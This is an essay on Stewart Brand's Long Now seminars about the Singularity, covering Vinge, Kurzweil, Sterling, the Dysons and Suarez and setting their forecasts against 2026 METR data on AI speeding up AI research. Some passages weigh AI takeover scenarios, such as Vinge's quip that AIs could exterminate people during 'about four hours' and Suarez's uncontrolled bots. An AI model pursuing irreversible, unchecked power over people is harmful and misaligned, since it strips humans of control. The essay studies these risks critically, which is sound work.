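# Stewart Brand's Long Now seminars on artificial intelligence and the Singularity

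## How the seminars worked and what Brand had written about the Singularity

The Seminars About Long-term Thinking (SALT) are a monthly series of public lectures that the American writer Stewart Brand started in San Francisco in 2003. Most have little to do with computers; topics have included asteroids and cloning mammoths. From the third evening on, though, Brand also invited people who build computers, study them or write novels about them. Their talks raised the question of whether there is any point in thinking long term if technology keeps accelerating.

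Brand became known in 1968 for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the American counterculture, and later co-founded the WELL, an early online community. In 1996 he set up the Long Now Foundation with the computer designer Danny Hillis and the musician Brian Eno. The nonprofit encourages people to think 10,000 years back and 10,000 years ahead, the "long now" of its name. Its best-known project is a mechanical clock, under construction in west Texas, that should run for 10,000 years. The foundation's *Civilizations with longer nows look after things better* calls Brand's 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now* "a kind of founding manifesto".

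The foundation said in its 2005 programme, *Seminars About Long-term Thinking*, that the lectures aimed to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". Brand chose the speakers for sixteen years and stepped back in 2019, according to the biography on his website. Others now run the series as Long Now Talks. It has had more than 400 speakers so far, according to the foundation's *Talks*.

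### From a talk to a summary

In *SALT*, an interview for the website Edge, Brand (2014) described how an evening worked. He found and invited the speakers, who came without pay. Many had just published a book, and he wanted them because a speaker has to have mastered a lot of material to speak for most of an hour. Everyone in the audience, usually more than 500 people by then, got a card for a name and a question. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who co-hosted the series, went through the cards during the talk and gave a selection to Brand, who went on stage and spent half an hour asking the speaker those questions and his own.

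In the first months Brand sorted the audience's question cards himself. When the futurist Peter Schwartz spoke on 12 December 2003, Brand told the audience to pass their cards along so that he could "process them", according to the Long Now Foundation's transcript. He asked people to sign their questions so that he could call out the name and the questioner could stand up.

Brand used stricter rules for debates. One speaker made a case for fifteen minutes and answered friendly questions from the opponent for ten. The opponent then had to summarize the case until the speaker agreed that the summary was right. After that they swapped roles, and the debate ended without a winner.

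After each talk Brand wrote a summary of a couple of hundred words, which the foundation emailed to members and posted online. He called this "the hardest, in some ways most interesting part" of the job. An hour of speech comes to about 9,000 words, so he left out well over nine-tenths of each talk and kept what he found worthwhile. The summaries are therefore good evidence of what caught his attention but much weaker evidence of what he believed about AI, because a fair summary of a claim could look the same whether he accepted or rejected it.

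Brand did not write everything on the talk pages. Kelly wrote some of the summaries. The text for Saffo and Brand's *Pace Layers Thinking* (2015), a talk Brand gave with the forecaster Paul Saffo, describes "Stewart" quipping and chuckling, so somebody else presumably wrote it. The page for Bruce Sterling's *The Singularity* (2004) opens with paragraphs on why people give up on the long term. They sound like Brand and use the word "techno-rapture", which also appears in his 1999 book, but they are unsigned.

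Questions also need careful attribution. Those Brand read from cards expressed other people's concerns, though he and Kelly chose which ones to ask. When he named the questioner, the recording is enough to identify who asked. Transcripts are less reliable than recordings. In the one from December 2003, Brand introduces himself as "Stewart Brian".

### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Brand's interest in runaway technology was at least ten years older than the seminars. In 1993 he guest-edited an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of the *Catalog*, and asked for an essay from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology forward so fast that "our old models must be discarded". In Vinge's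 account, such minds would design still better minds, in less time each round, and people living before the change could not predict what would follow it.

He allowed for several routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. Superhuman intellect was essential to the idea, because he thought fast progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. That window is still open, and some people in the industry think it has begun. In August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proclaimed that we are already in the Singularity. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 noted his claim with some scorn in *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026).

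Brand's short introduction to the essay is the earliest statement of his position covered here. He wrote that Vinge's vision "has haunted me" since he encountered it in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). He added a point Vinge had not made, that acceleration was already distorting institutions and expectations, whether or not an "event horizon" lay ahead.

### The 1999 chapter

Six years later Brand built that remark into *The Singularity*, chapter 4 of *The Clock of the Long Now*. The chapter begins with the astrophysics. When a giant star above a certain critical mass dies, it collapses until its gravity is so strong that even light can't escape. The event horizon is where things vanish from view, and the singularity is the point at the center where, in Stephen Hawking's words, our ability to predict the future breaks down. Brand thought the metaphor had caught on because it answers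 a question many people were asking: what happens if technology "just keeps accelerating"?

In Vinge's *Across Realtime*, a few characters sit out a stretch of history inside devices called bobbles, which cut them off from time. When they emerge, the rest of humanity is gone. They work out that innovations had first taken years, then months, then days, and that the record stops there. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that the Singularity would really happen within his readers' lifetimes. By 1999, Brand reported, some enthusiasts had settled on 2035, give or take a few years.

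The chapter reproduces a graph that Tom McKendree drew in 1994 at the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft. It shows technologies rising and giving way to more powerful successors, each with a shorter run than the one before. The shortening distinguishes this curve from ordinary exponential growth, in which capability doubles at a fixed interval. If every technology lasted half as long as its predecessor, an endless series would fit into twice the lifetime of the first, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Real technologies can't keep succeeding each other at this pace forever, but the sum shows how a trend of this shape could reach a limit on a particular date.

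People disagreed about what would set it off. Brand listed four candidates:

- Believers in nanotechnology expected the turning point when someone built microscopic machines that could copy themselves.
- Others expected computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to speed one another up until they fused into "a new order of life".
- Vinge's own choice was machine intelligence, or machine-enhanced human intelligence, that overtakes ours and takes charge of its own improvement.
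- Vinge had also suggested that the Internet might "suddenly awaken".

Brand didn't choose among them. AI takes up a sentence or so of the chapter, which is worth remembering when reading it now.

Brand was more interested in how the idea affects people who hold it. He wrote that the mere prospect of a Singularity changes behavior, "whether or not it will actually occur". People had begun to speak of the near future in months and the distant future in years. They treated anything some decades off as unknowable and stopped trying to understand it. Under those conditions, haste becomes a virtue instead of a vice, and conduct that once looked reckless passes for "swift and decisive action".

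Brand then returned to the black hole. Gravity near a singularity stretches a falling traveler "like taffy", and he feared that acceleration would do the same to society. Some people would ride each new technology over the horizon while others lagged behind, still feeling its pull but no longer able to see it. Eventually, only those near the leading edge would be able to understand the world at all. He called the Singularity a frightening prospect, but ended by assuming that humanity would "dodge it or finesse it". One way to do so, he wrote, was to warn early and begin to build in correctives.

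### Two claims of different strength

Brand's claim about behavior requires only that people expect a Singularity, so it would hold even if the whole idea were nonsense. He based the claim on how people around him talked and offered no measurements. His co-founder, Hillis, gave some supporting testimony in a passage that circulated with the discussion of the book, saying that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life and that 2030 seemed too far off to think about. Hillis attributed part of this to the three zeros of the year 2000, which made a convenient barrier. If the calendar was a major cause, people's horizons should have lengthened again after the millennium, and Brand's chapter gives no way to separate the calendar's effect from that of expecting a Singularity.

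The expectation that humanity will dodge the Singularity is much weaker, since Brand supports it in the chapter only with "I assume" and doesn't say what the correctives would be. In 1993 he had published the obvious objection, Vinge's argument that the Singularity will happen if it can, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. (Vinge did think people could influence the starting conditions, as a small push can steer an avalanche, and "finesse" may mean something close to that.) Brand's remedy is also in some tension with his diagnosis, because if the prospect of a Singularity makes people hasty, warning them about it could make them hastier.

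Brand (2000) returned to the problem a year later in *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, an essay for *Time* magazine. He contrasted cars and telephones, which changed society and then settled down, with computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology, whose products help make the next generation of the same technology, as when engineers use new chips to design better ones. He wrote that civilization perhaps needed a "NOT-SO-FAST button", but granted that if one country gave up the next technological revolution, another would gladly take it. So he looked for things that might slow progress without anyone planning it: an ageing population tired of new gadgets, religious objections, political resistance, even terrorism. He also explained more plainly why short horizons are dangerous. Constant revolution makes planning difficult, and a society that stops planning becomes brittle. His forecast, reasoned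 but loose, was that progress would tend toward a "dynamic middle", much slower than optimists expected and much faster than pessimists thought people could bear.

### The extropians read the book

In January 2001 the chapter came up on the email list of the extropians, technological optimists who hoped to outgrow human limits, including death. Many on the list took a Singularity for granted and were likely to object to the chapter. The Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick, who called the Singularity "the Spike", asked what Brand's book said about it. Anders Sandberg (2001), a Swedish member of the list, replied that Brand and his colleagues disapproved of the Singularity as a planning horizon because it gives people an excuse to discount the distant future. They saw it as one possible scenario, and an unattractive one that people might deliberately avoid. Sandberg still liked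 the book. He thought the clock was meant to affect people in the present, so a later upheaval would not cancel its value.

After finding a copy of Brand's book, Broderick (2001) was blunter, writing, "Somehow, I don't think he gets it." He read Brand as seeing a tsunami coming and proposing to sit it out, though he thought McKendree's graph was the best picture of the Spike he had seen. A day later, having finished the book, Broderick was much more sympathetic, but he still thought Brand was misguided if anything as abrupt as a Spike was coming. His best example came from the book itself. In 1869 the Swedish parliament ordered an oak forest planted for the navy of the 1990s. The oaks grew as intended, but the navy no longer needed them. Broderick suggested that accelerating technology would make almost any long-term plan obsolete in this way, an effect he named "teleological corrosion".

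Barbara Lamar (2001), who knew Brand's earlier work but not this book, defended him with a story he liked to tell about medieval builders in Oxford who planted oaks to replace their roof beams centuries later. She pointed out that the builders knew about discontinuity, having seen the Black Death, and planted the trees anyway. This is a good answer to the charge that upheaval makes planning pointless, but a weaker one to Vinge, because the plague didn't replace the people who would need the beams with something more intelligent. Sandberg had described the disagreement most exactly, in a passage Lamar quoted: Brand thinks change has always been nearly smooth in the long run, and Singularity believers think this will not hold forever.

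Brand (2001) then joined the discussion, thanking the list for the "delicious dialogue" and saying he was ready to love the term "teleological corrosion" if someone would tell him what it meant. He argued that people who live for centuries have to live with the consequences of what they do, and that this "infinite responsibility" might itself slow the acceleration. He doubted that longer life would keep people young in spirit. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and later a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, replied that no human mind could live to a thousand without changes to the mind itself. When Brand pictured the very old as weary, bored and suicidal, Yudkowsky asked how he could know, and told him that the long view meant "looking past change".

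These replies dealt with ageing. Broderick's harder complaint was that Brand had not considered "self-rewriting AIs". The book has no real answer to this, because a longer-lived, more responsible humanity would slow change only if humans still controlled its pace.

### Pace layers

Although he was a critic, Broderick urged everyone on the list to read chapter 7, which comes closest in the book to explaining the missing correctives. Brand divides a civilization into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. His caption says, "The fast layers innovate; the slow layers stabilize." New things start near the top, where failure does little harm, and the layers below adopt what proves useful and restrain the rest. *Traction Heroes Ep. 39* (2026) quotes a passage from the book in which Brand sums this up as "Fast learns, slow remembers"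 and adds that the fast parts get all the attention while the slow parts have all the power.

Brand adapted the model from the architect Frank Duffy, who saw a building as a set of layers that wear out at different rates. Brand settled the labels after a conversation with Eno in December 1996, changing "art" to "fashion" and "government" to "governance".

In this model, trouble comes when one layer grows at the expense of the others. A Singularity would be the extreme case, with technology moving too fast for law or custom to respond at all. The model explains why Brand expected resistance from the lower layers, but it can't show that the resistance would be strong enough. When an audience member asked about the diagram in 2015, Brand cheerfully called it "a data free document".

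### The talks on AI, computing and acceleration

The seminars let Brand try these ideas on people who knew the technology. For Sterling's evening in June 2004, the Long Now Foundation's programme offered the 1999 chapter as background reading. The foundation's *Seminar List View* has 285 past events up to autumn 2024, in order but without dates, and only a small share of the titles concern computing or acceleration. The organizers kept booking such talks after 2019, but Brand no longer curated the series, so their choices of speaker are weak evidence about him. The foundation scheduled Kate Darling for August 2021 and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Kate Crawford for autumn 2025, and Thurston and Agüera y Arcas's *On Interdependence* followed in 2026.

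| Date | Speaker | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2004 | George Dyson | There's Plenty of Room at the Top |
| 11 June 2004 | Bruce Sterling | The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | Kurzweil's Law |
| 2005 | Esther, Freeman and George Dyson | The Difficulty of Looking Far Ahead |
| 2007 | Vernor Vinge | What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen? |
| 2008 | Daniel Suarez | Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality |
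| 2012 | Tim O'Reilly | Birth of the Global Mind |
| 2013 | George Dyson | No Time Is There |
| 2014 | Kevin Kelly | Technium Unbound |
| 27 January 2015 | Paul Saffo and Stewart Brand | Pace Layers Thinking |
| 2015 | Ramez Naam | Enhancing Humans, Advancing Humanity |
| 2016 | Brian Christian | Algorithms to Live By |
| 2016 | Kevin Kelly | The Next 30 Digital Years |
| 2016 | Seth Lloyd | Quantum Computer Reality |
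| 2019 | John Brockman | Possible Minds |
| 2019 | Ian McEwan | Machines Like Me |
| 2020 | Genevieve Bell | The 4th Industrial Revolution: Responsible & Secure AI |
| 10 August 2021 | Kate Darling | The New Breed |
| 16 September 2025 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas | What is Intelligence? |
| 12 November 2025 | Kate Crawford | Mapping Time |
| 22 October 2026 | Baratunde Thurston and Blaise Agüera y Arcas | On Interdependence |

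## The Singularity debated on stage, 2004 to 2007: Sterling, Kurzweil, Freeman Dyson and Vinge

### Sterling and the missing definition

Bruce Sterling, a science fiction writer and technology journalist, spoke on the Singularity in June 2004. Brand introduced the evening with the worry from his 1999 chapter that people assume technology will soon make the world unimaginable, so long-term thinking "must be either impossible or irrelevant". The passage is unsigned on the talk page, but Brand (2004) published the same words under his own name in *Bruce Sterling* three days after the talk.

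Sterling's main objection was that nobody had defined "intelligence". If the term is left vague, he said, it becomes very easy to "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". The joke has a serious point, because Vinge's argument needs intelligence to be something a machine can have more of and can use to get still more. If intelligence is instead a set of separate skills, a machine could improve quickly at most of them and stall on the one it needs for the next improvement.

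Sterling also offered the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as precedents for the Singularity. He said the bomb came suddenly and seemed to open a new era, then became one more of the world's tools and problems. LSD had felt world-changing but was now mostly gone. These are weak precedents because a bomb can't design a better bomb, and Vinge's argument depends on machines that design better machines. Sterling's remark that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible is even weaker, because Vinge's predicted window only opened in 2005. His point that growth is uneven is stronger. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, but water networks hadn't, and water was running short.

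Sterling expected that if something like a Singularity did come, there would be several, all messy and on different schedules. The people living through them would find most things banal and wouldn't feel "post" anything. That matters for Brand's worry, because planning makes sense in the periods between upheavals.

Brand's chapter had called for correctives without naming any. Sterling, as Brand reported, offered three ways to stop a runaway technology:

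- Scientists could honor restraint instead of the most dangerous new work, with a kind of Nobel Prize for relinquishment.
- Commerce could destroy the prestige of science by turning researchers into mercenaries, though he thought this would still be dangerous.
- A Singularity technology could level a few cities, after which a world government would watch and jail the technologists.

Only the first is a policy anyone would choose. Something like the second has since been tried in AI, where companies took over much of the leading research and the work sped up.

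Sterling said he was close to the people who want to give up selected technologies, and he gave a reason: "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about." Brand didn't record any further explanation. The worry has aged better than most of the talk, and it requires only software that does mental work cheaply and in bulk, not superhuman minds.

### Kurzweil's law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued the opposite case on 23 September 2005, to an audience of 650. In *Ray Kurzweil*, Brand headed his summary "Escape velocity". Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is that "technology and evolutionary processes progress in an exponential fashion". Each stage supplies the tools for the next, and when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

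In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) had given a small model of this. Suppose that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Then both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises and the result is a double exponential, although the formula Kurzweil printed for this case has the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth. Either way, the curve stays finite on every date. Kurzweil accepted this and said the Singularity would look like a rupture only to people with today's minds.

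Kurzweil showed graph after graph, from the price of transistors to the cost of sequencing DNA. "I was impressed that the growth curves ignore apparent shocks," Brand wrote in the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005). The dot-com boom and bust had seemed like a big event, but he couldn't find a blip for it on Kurzweil's curve of online sales.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 years

Brand reported that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the next 90 years will bring changes "equivalent to the last 10,000 years", and the next 100 years will bring as much change as the last 20,000.

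The totals can be reproduced by setting today's rate at one year of progress per year and counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then gives 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress and the second 10 × 4 = 40. Nine decades give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,220, and ten give 20,460. This overcounts, because the rate is lower until the end of each decade. With smooth growth, the total after T years is (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), or about 7,400 for 90 years and 14,800 for 100. Kurzweil seems to have used end-of-decade rates. In 2001 he wrote that a century of progress would take only 25 years, which fits 20 + 40 for the first two decades plus 40 for five years at eight times today's rate. With smooth growth, it would take about 30 years.

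The unit matters much more than the method. Kurzweil's essay has 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate of progress, that is". Brand's summary has the last 10,000 years as they actually happened, and those were far slower. Run the same doubling backwards and all progress up to now comes to 10 / ln 2, about 14 years at today's rate. The next ten years would then add another 14. So on Kurzweil's assumptions a single decade would match the last 10,000 years, and ninety years would bring about 500 times as much. Brand's version sounds extreme, and it understates the claim enormously. (Kurzweil may have put it loosely on stage, so the slip isn't necessarily Brand's.)

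A result like that should raise doubts about the unit, because nobody can measure "a year of progress" the way they can count the transistors on a chip.

### Kurzweil's dates

His forecasts that came with dates are easier to check. The table lists some from the talk and some from the 2001 essay, with a rough score as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear into clothing, bodies and buildings | 2010 | Missed; people carried phones |
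| Linked devices all act as servers in a "World Wide Mesh" | 2010 | Missed; computing moved into data centers |
| Displays project images onto the retina | 2010 | Missed, except in niche devices |
| Search engines offer information unasked | 2010 | About two years late |
| Supercomputers match the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | About two years late |
| Computers read and model what they have read | 2011–2020 | Held, near the end of the decade |
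| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | 2023 | Missed by a factor of at least ten |
| $1,000 buys a thousand times that | 2030 | Far behind |
| Nanobots enhance the nervous system | 2030 | No sign yet |
| Scientists have reverse-engineered the brain | 2030 | Not yet |

Kurzweil's forecast about reading is the impressive one, and it came true by a method he had ranked second. He thought copying the brain's design was the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence. Engineers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, an approach he had mentioned more briefly. This worked without anyone having to understand the brain first, and before $1,000 could buy the hardware he thought machines would need.

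Kurzweil said that believers in the Singularity considered him somewhat conservative because he expected a soft takeoff, in which machines move gradually from human-level to far greater intelligence, rather than a hard takeoff, in which the change is sudden.

### Is anything allowed to stay slow?

Kelly read out a question from Brand, who asked Kurzweil whether, with everything speeding up, there was anything that "will or should remain slow". By Brand's account, it was the only question that made Kurzweil pause, and he paused for a very long time, in "sort of a stunned silence". Kurzweil finally said that even meditation would go quicker. After another pause, he added politely that it might *seem* slow.

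The question tests whether the law has exceptions. If everything accelerated, no slow pace layers would be left to provide the stability Brand attributed to them. Kurzweil addressed only whether anything *will* stay slow, not whether anything *should*, which was probably what Brand most wanted to know.

His reply makes sense on his own terms. If a mind runs a thousand times faster, an hour of meditation takes less than four seconds by the clock and still feels like an hour. But an oak would grow no faster, and to such a mind it would seem to grow a thousand times more slowly. Nature, Brand's lowest layer, could plausibly stay slow, at least until someone re-engineers it.

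Twelve days later, on 5 October 2005, an audience member put nearly the same question to the physicist Freeman Dyson and two of his children, the historian George and the technology investor Esther: what won't change? Brand led the conversation, but Kelly wrote it up in *Freeman and Esther Dyson*, so the "I" who asks the Dysons what they have changed their minds about is Kelly.

George's answer was friendship. People in the early native tribes he had studied each had 12 good friends and 30 close acquaintances, and he thought people's cell phones showed about the same numbers. Freeman went further and denied that change was accelerating. "I don't see things going faster," he said in the Long Now Foundation's *The Difficulty of Looking Far Ahead* (2005). "It is an illusion." He said his mother, who had gone from a pony cart to crossing the ocean by jet, had seen more change than he had.

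Dyson's example covers only one life and one technology, but it counts against a law that is supposed to cover all technology, because transport sped up hugely in his mother's lifetime and then mostly stopped. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about information technology, for which Kurzweil had data and Dyson offered none. Each man chose the trend that suited his argument. Dyson said that "the hardest thing to foresee is how long things take," and he was candid about his own record: nuclear power had taken much longer than he thought, and he had once expected to fly to Saturn himself.

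Brand, who had hoped in 2001 that very long lives would make people more responsible, asked Freeman Dyson, then 81, about engineering such lives. Dyson thought curing death would be the worst thing that could happen, because the old would never make room for the young and science would end. He also thought a cure was unavoidable, and that the young would need other worlds where they could be in charge.

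### Vinge plans for being wrong

Vernor Vinge, who had given the Singularity its name, spoke on 15 February 2007. In his slides, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he granted that a Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition", so he talked about futures without one. He still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future".

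The summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) calls the Singularity "the most likely outcome", leaving out Vinge's restriction to non-catastrophic outcomes. This changes the claim, because Vinge's wording allows that a catastrophe could be more likely than the Singularity.

Vinge's premise was that people never work out how to "do the software". Big projects fail more and more spectacularly, until people can only abandon them. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in space. Customers stop paying for faster hardware that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though it has hit no physical barrier. Research that depends on better computers then stagnates, and strong AI never arrives. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured nerds in old people's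 homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was. He had described a similar failure in 1993, but in that version hardware stalled first, because nobody could automate its design.

Three futures could follow, which he drew as graphs of technological power against population:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" ends civilization.
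- In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully to around 3 billion, and education and good communication make people wiser than their elites.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries follow one another for millennia.

Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He proposed self-sufficient settlements in space as a remedy, because humanity has only one civilization to learn from and can't tell which risks are deadly. He also wanted research into longer, healthier lives, arguing that someone who may be around in 500 years naturally takes the long view. On this he sided with Brand against Dyson.

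Someone who thinks a Singularity is likely can still plan for the case where it doesn't come, since the plans matter only in that case. This is the best answer in the four talks to whether acceleration makes long-term thinking pointless.

### The forecasts against 2026

The software premise has held up poorly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported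 new tests of public models in November. They added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. The tasks largely involve software. Vinge's first symptom of failure was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers, which is plainly no longer true. The measure also avoids Sterling's complaint, because it doesn't need a definition of intelligence.

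METR does give its models and human testers well-specified problems with little background, and real jobs are messier. Ramez Naam, who spoke in Brand's series in 2015, thinks the gap is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours, which was reconstructed from other benchmark scores, but Naam's warning about messy work seems right. The warning bears on how fast AI is improving and doesn't support the idea that software has stalled.

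Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 looks more plausible than it did in 2007. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI research, the loop Vinge described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Kurzweil had allowed ten years for the pace of progress to double. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

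In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their own forecasts forward in response to that estimate. They now think automated researchers will probably surpass the best human teams in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. That would be about three years before the end of Vinge's window.

### "About four hours"

Vinge told the 2007 audience he wasn't convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. He had been gloomier in 1993, when he listed physical extinction as one possibility. Someone asked how long the dangerous period would last, when AIs could wipe people out but weren't yet wise enough to spare them. Vinge answered, "About four hours." The questioner was presumably Brand, but the summary is unsigned and identifies the questioner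 only as "I".

The joke is good but not very comforting. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. To that mind, four hours would be like 450 years or so, ample time to do something irreversible.

Brand's question and Vinge's answer also both assume, without argument, that wisdom quickly follows capability. Vinge thought an AI would spare people out of prudence, but that protects them only while they are the best backup available, and a very capable AI might build a better one. Getting better at reaching goals also doesn't give a machine any particular reason to adopt goals that include human beings. Brand was usually good at finding the hidden assumption in a talk about acceleration, as he had with Kurzweil, but this time his own question contained one.

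Tests of current models provide a little evidence on this point. In METR's November tests, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Judging an argument is very different from wisdom, but the same models can handle programming tasks that take an expert many hours, and their judgment is still weaker than their programming.

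## Computing as a living system: George Dyson, Daniel Suarez and Kevin Kelly, 2004 to 2014

The Singularity speakers argued mainly about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. George Dyson, Daniel Suarez and Kevin Kelly were more interested in what huge numbers of fairly stupid programs and machines do together, and all three compared the result to living things.

### Dyson and the five-kilobyte world

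George Dyson gave two solo talks and appeared with his father and sister in 2005. Brand announced the first solo talk a month beforehand, at Schwartz's talk, and said Dyson was looking at how very large-scale computing would affect very long-term thinking.

Dyson began both talks with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he grew up. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Julian Bigelow had a computer there for designing hydrogen bombs. Its memory held 5 kilobytes, about as much as half a second of MP3 audio. At first the code was sound and the hardware kept failing, but within a few years the hardware was reliable and most problems were in the growing code. Vinge later based his Age of Failed Dreams on this trouble with software.

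According to Brand's summary of Dyson (2004), *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Nils Barricelli ran the first artificial life programs on the Princeton machine in 1953. Digital creatures competed and evolved in the machine's memory. Barricelli called the process "symbiogenetic", after the theory that new kinds of organism arise when existing ones merge. Dyson concluded that code is "just another system of genetics". He thought computation was still a parasite on people but was probably becoming part of life itself. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, an interview for Edge, Dyson insisted that this was "not a metaphor".

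Evolution requires copying, variation and selection. In Barricelli's experiment, all three happened inside the computer. Ordinary software also spreads in altered copies, but when Dyson spoke, people made nearly all the changes and chose which versions to keep. Software could still evolve this way, as wheat did under farmers, but only at the pace set by programmers and their customers. Barricelli's experiment is therefore weak evidence that commercial code would escape human control.

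Danny Hillis, who had also experimented with artificial life, noted that nobody was running a really long computation. The longest took about a year. Brand added in his summary that maybe Long Now should start some.

### "No time is there"

Dyson's second talk, *No Time Is There* (Dyson, 2013), took its title from something Bigelow told him in 1999: "Sequence is different from time. No time is there." In his summary, Brand (2013) presented this as the reason the digital world keeps accelerating relative to ours.

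Suppose a program adds up 10,000 numbers, one after another. A machine that does 10,000 additions a second finishes in one second, and a machine a million times faster finishes in a millionth of a second. The program and the total are the same on both machines, so neither shows which machine did the work. The program sets the order of the steps but not how long each one takes. Now suppose somebody types one letter a second. The slow machine does 10,000 additions between letters and the fast one does 10 billion, so measured in additions, the typist is a million times slower on the fast machine.

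The Princeton group's own work is a good illustration. Between 1951 and 1957 they studied nuclear reactions that take billionths of a second and stars that change over billions of years, a range of 26 orders of magnitude. Inside the machine, both were just series of steps. (Dyson elsewhere described the bits that represent sequence as "differences in time", in Edge's *Turing's Cathedral*. This fits with Bigelow's remark if "time" there means order and not duration.)

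The argument explains why the digital world can speed up without limit under its own rules, but the actual speedup depends on engineers building faster hardware. If they stopped, programs would still run on sequence, but the typist would stop getting slower relative to them. Something like this had already begun by 2013. The clock speeds of ordinary processors had barely risen for about eight years, and manufacturers were adding speed mostly by running more operations in parallel, which helps little when each step has to wait for the one before.

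Bigelow's distinction also gives a better answer than Kurzweil gave when Brand asked what will stay slow. Anything that has to wait for the physical world, such as a medical trial, will stay slow.

Dyson took comfort from how wild the digital world was. Alan Turing had proved that there is no general method for predicting what a program will do, so often the only way to find out is to run it. Dyson inferred that no government or company could establish a complete digital dictatorship. That doesn't follow from Turing's result, which only rules out a method that works for every program. A would-be dictator only needs to control some useful programs, many of which are quite predictable.

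### Suarez and the dangerous stupidity of bots

Daniel Suarez, a software consultant who had self-published the thriller *Daemon*, made nearly the opposite argument on 8 August 2008. He thought people were watching for the wrong kind of takeover. The summary of his talk, *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon: Bot-Mediated Reality"* (Saffo, 2008), has Paul Saffo's byline, although a link on the same page credits Peter Schwartz.

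Suarez used "bots" to mean programs that act on their own, from spam senders to the software that calculates credit scores. Saffo described them in Suarez (2008), *Daemon*, as narrow AI at best, meaning software that can do only one kind of task. They were still dangerous, because "parasites don't need to be smart to be dangerous".

Suarez mainly feared that software would concentrate power. A bank that wanted to refuse loans to a whole neighbourhood once needed its loan officers to cooperate, and some of them would have objected or made exceptions. If a program makes the decision, whoever controls the program needs nobody's cooperation. If programs make enough decisions, a few people can run society while everyone else loses any say in it, and perhaps any understanding of how it works. In his worst case, the one person who knows the password to a corporate bot dies and nobody controls it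 any more. Sterling had a similar fear about industrialized cognition, and Suarez added the political consequences.

Suarez's remedy was a new internet with democratic values written into its code. It would start as an encrypted "darknet" that only verified humans could enter. People would have tools to spot bots in the physical world, and a few tame bots would help them.

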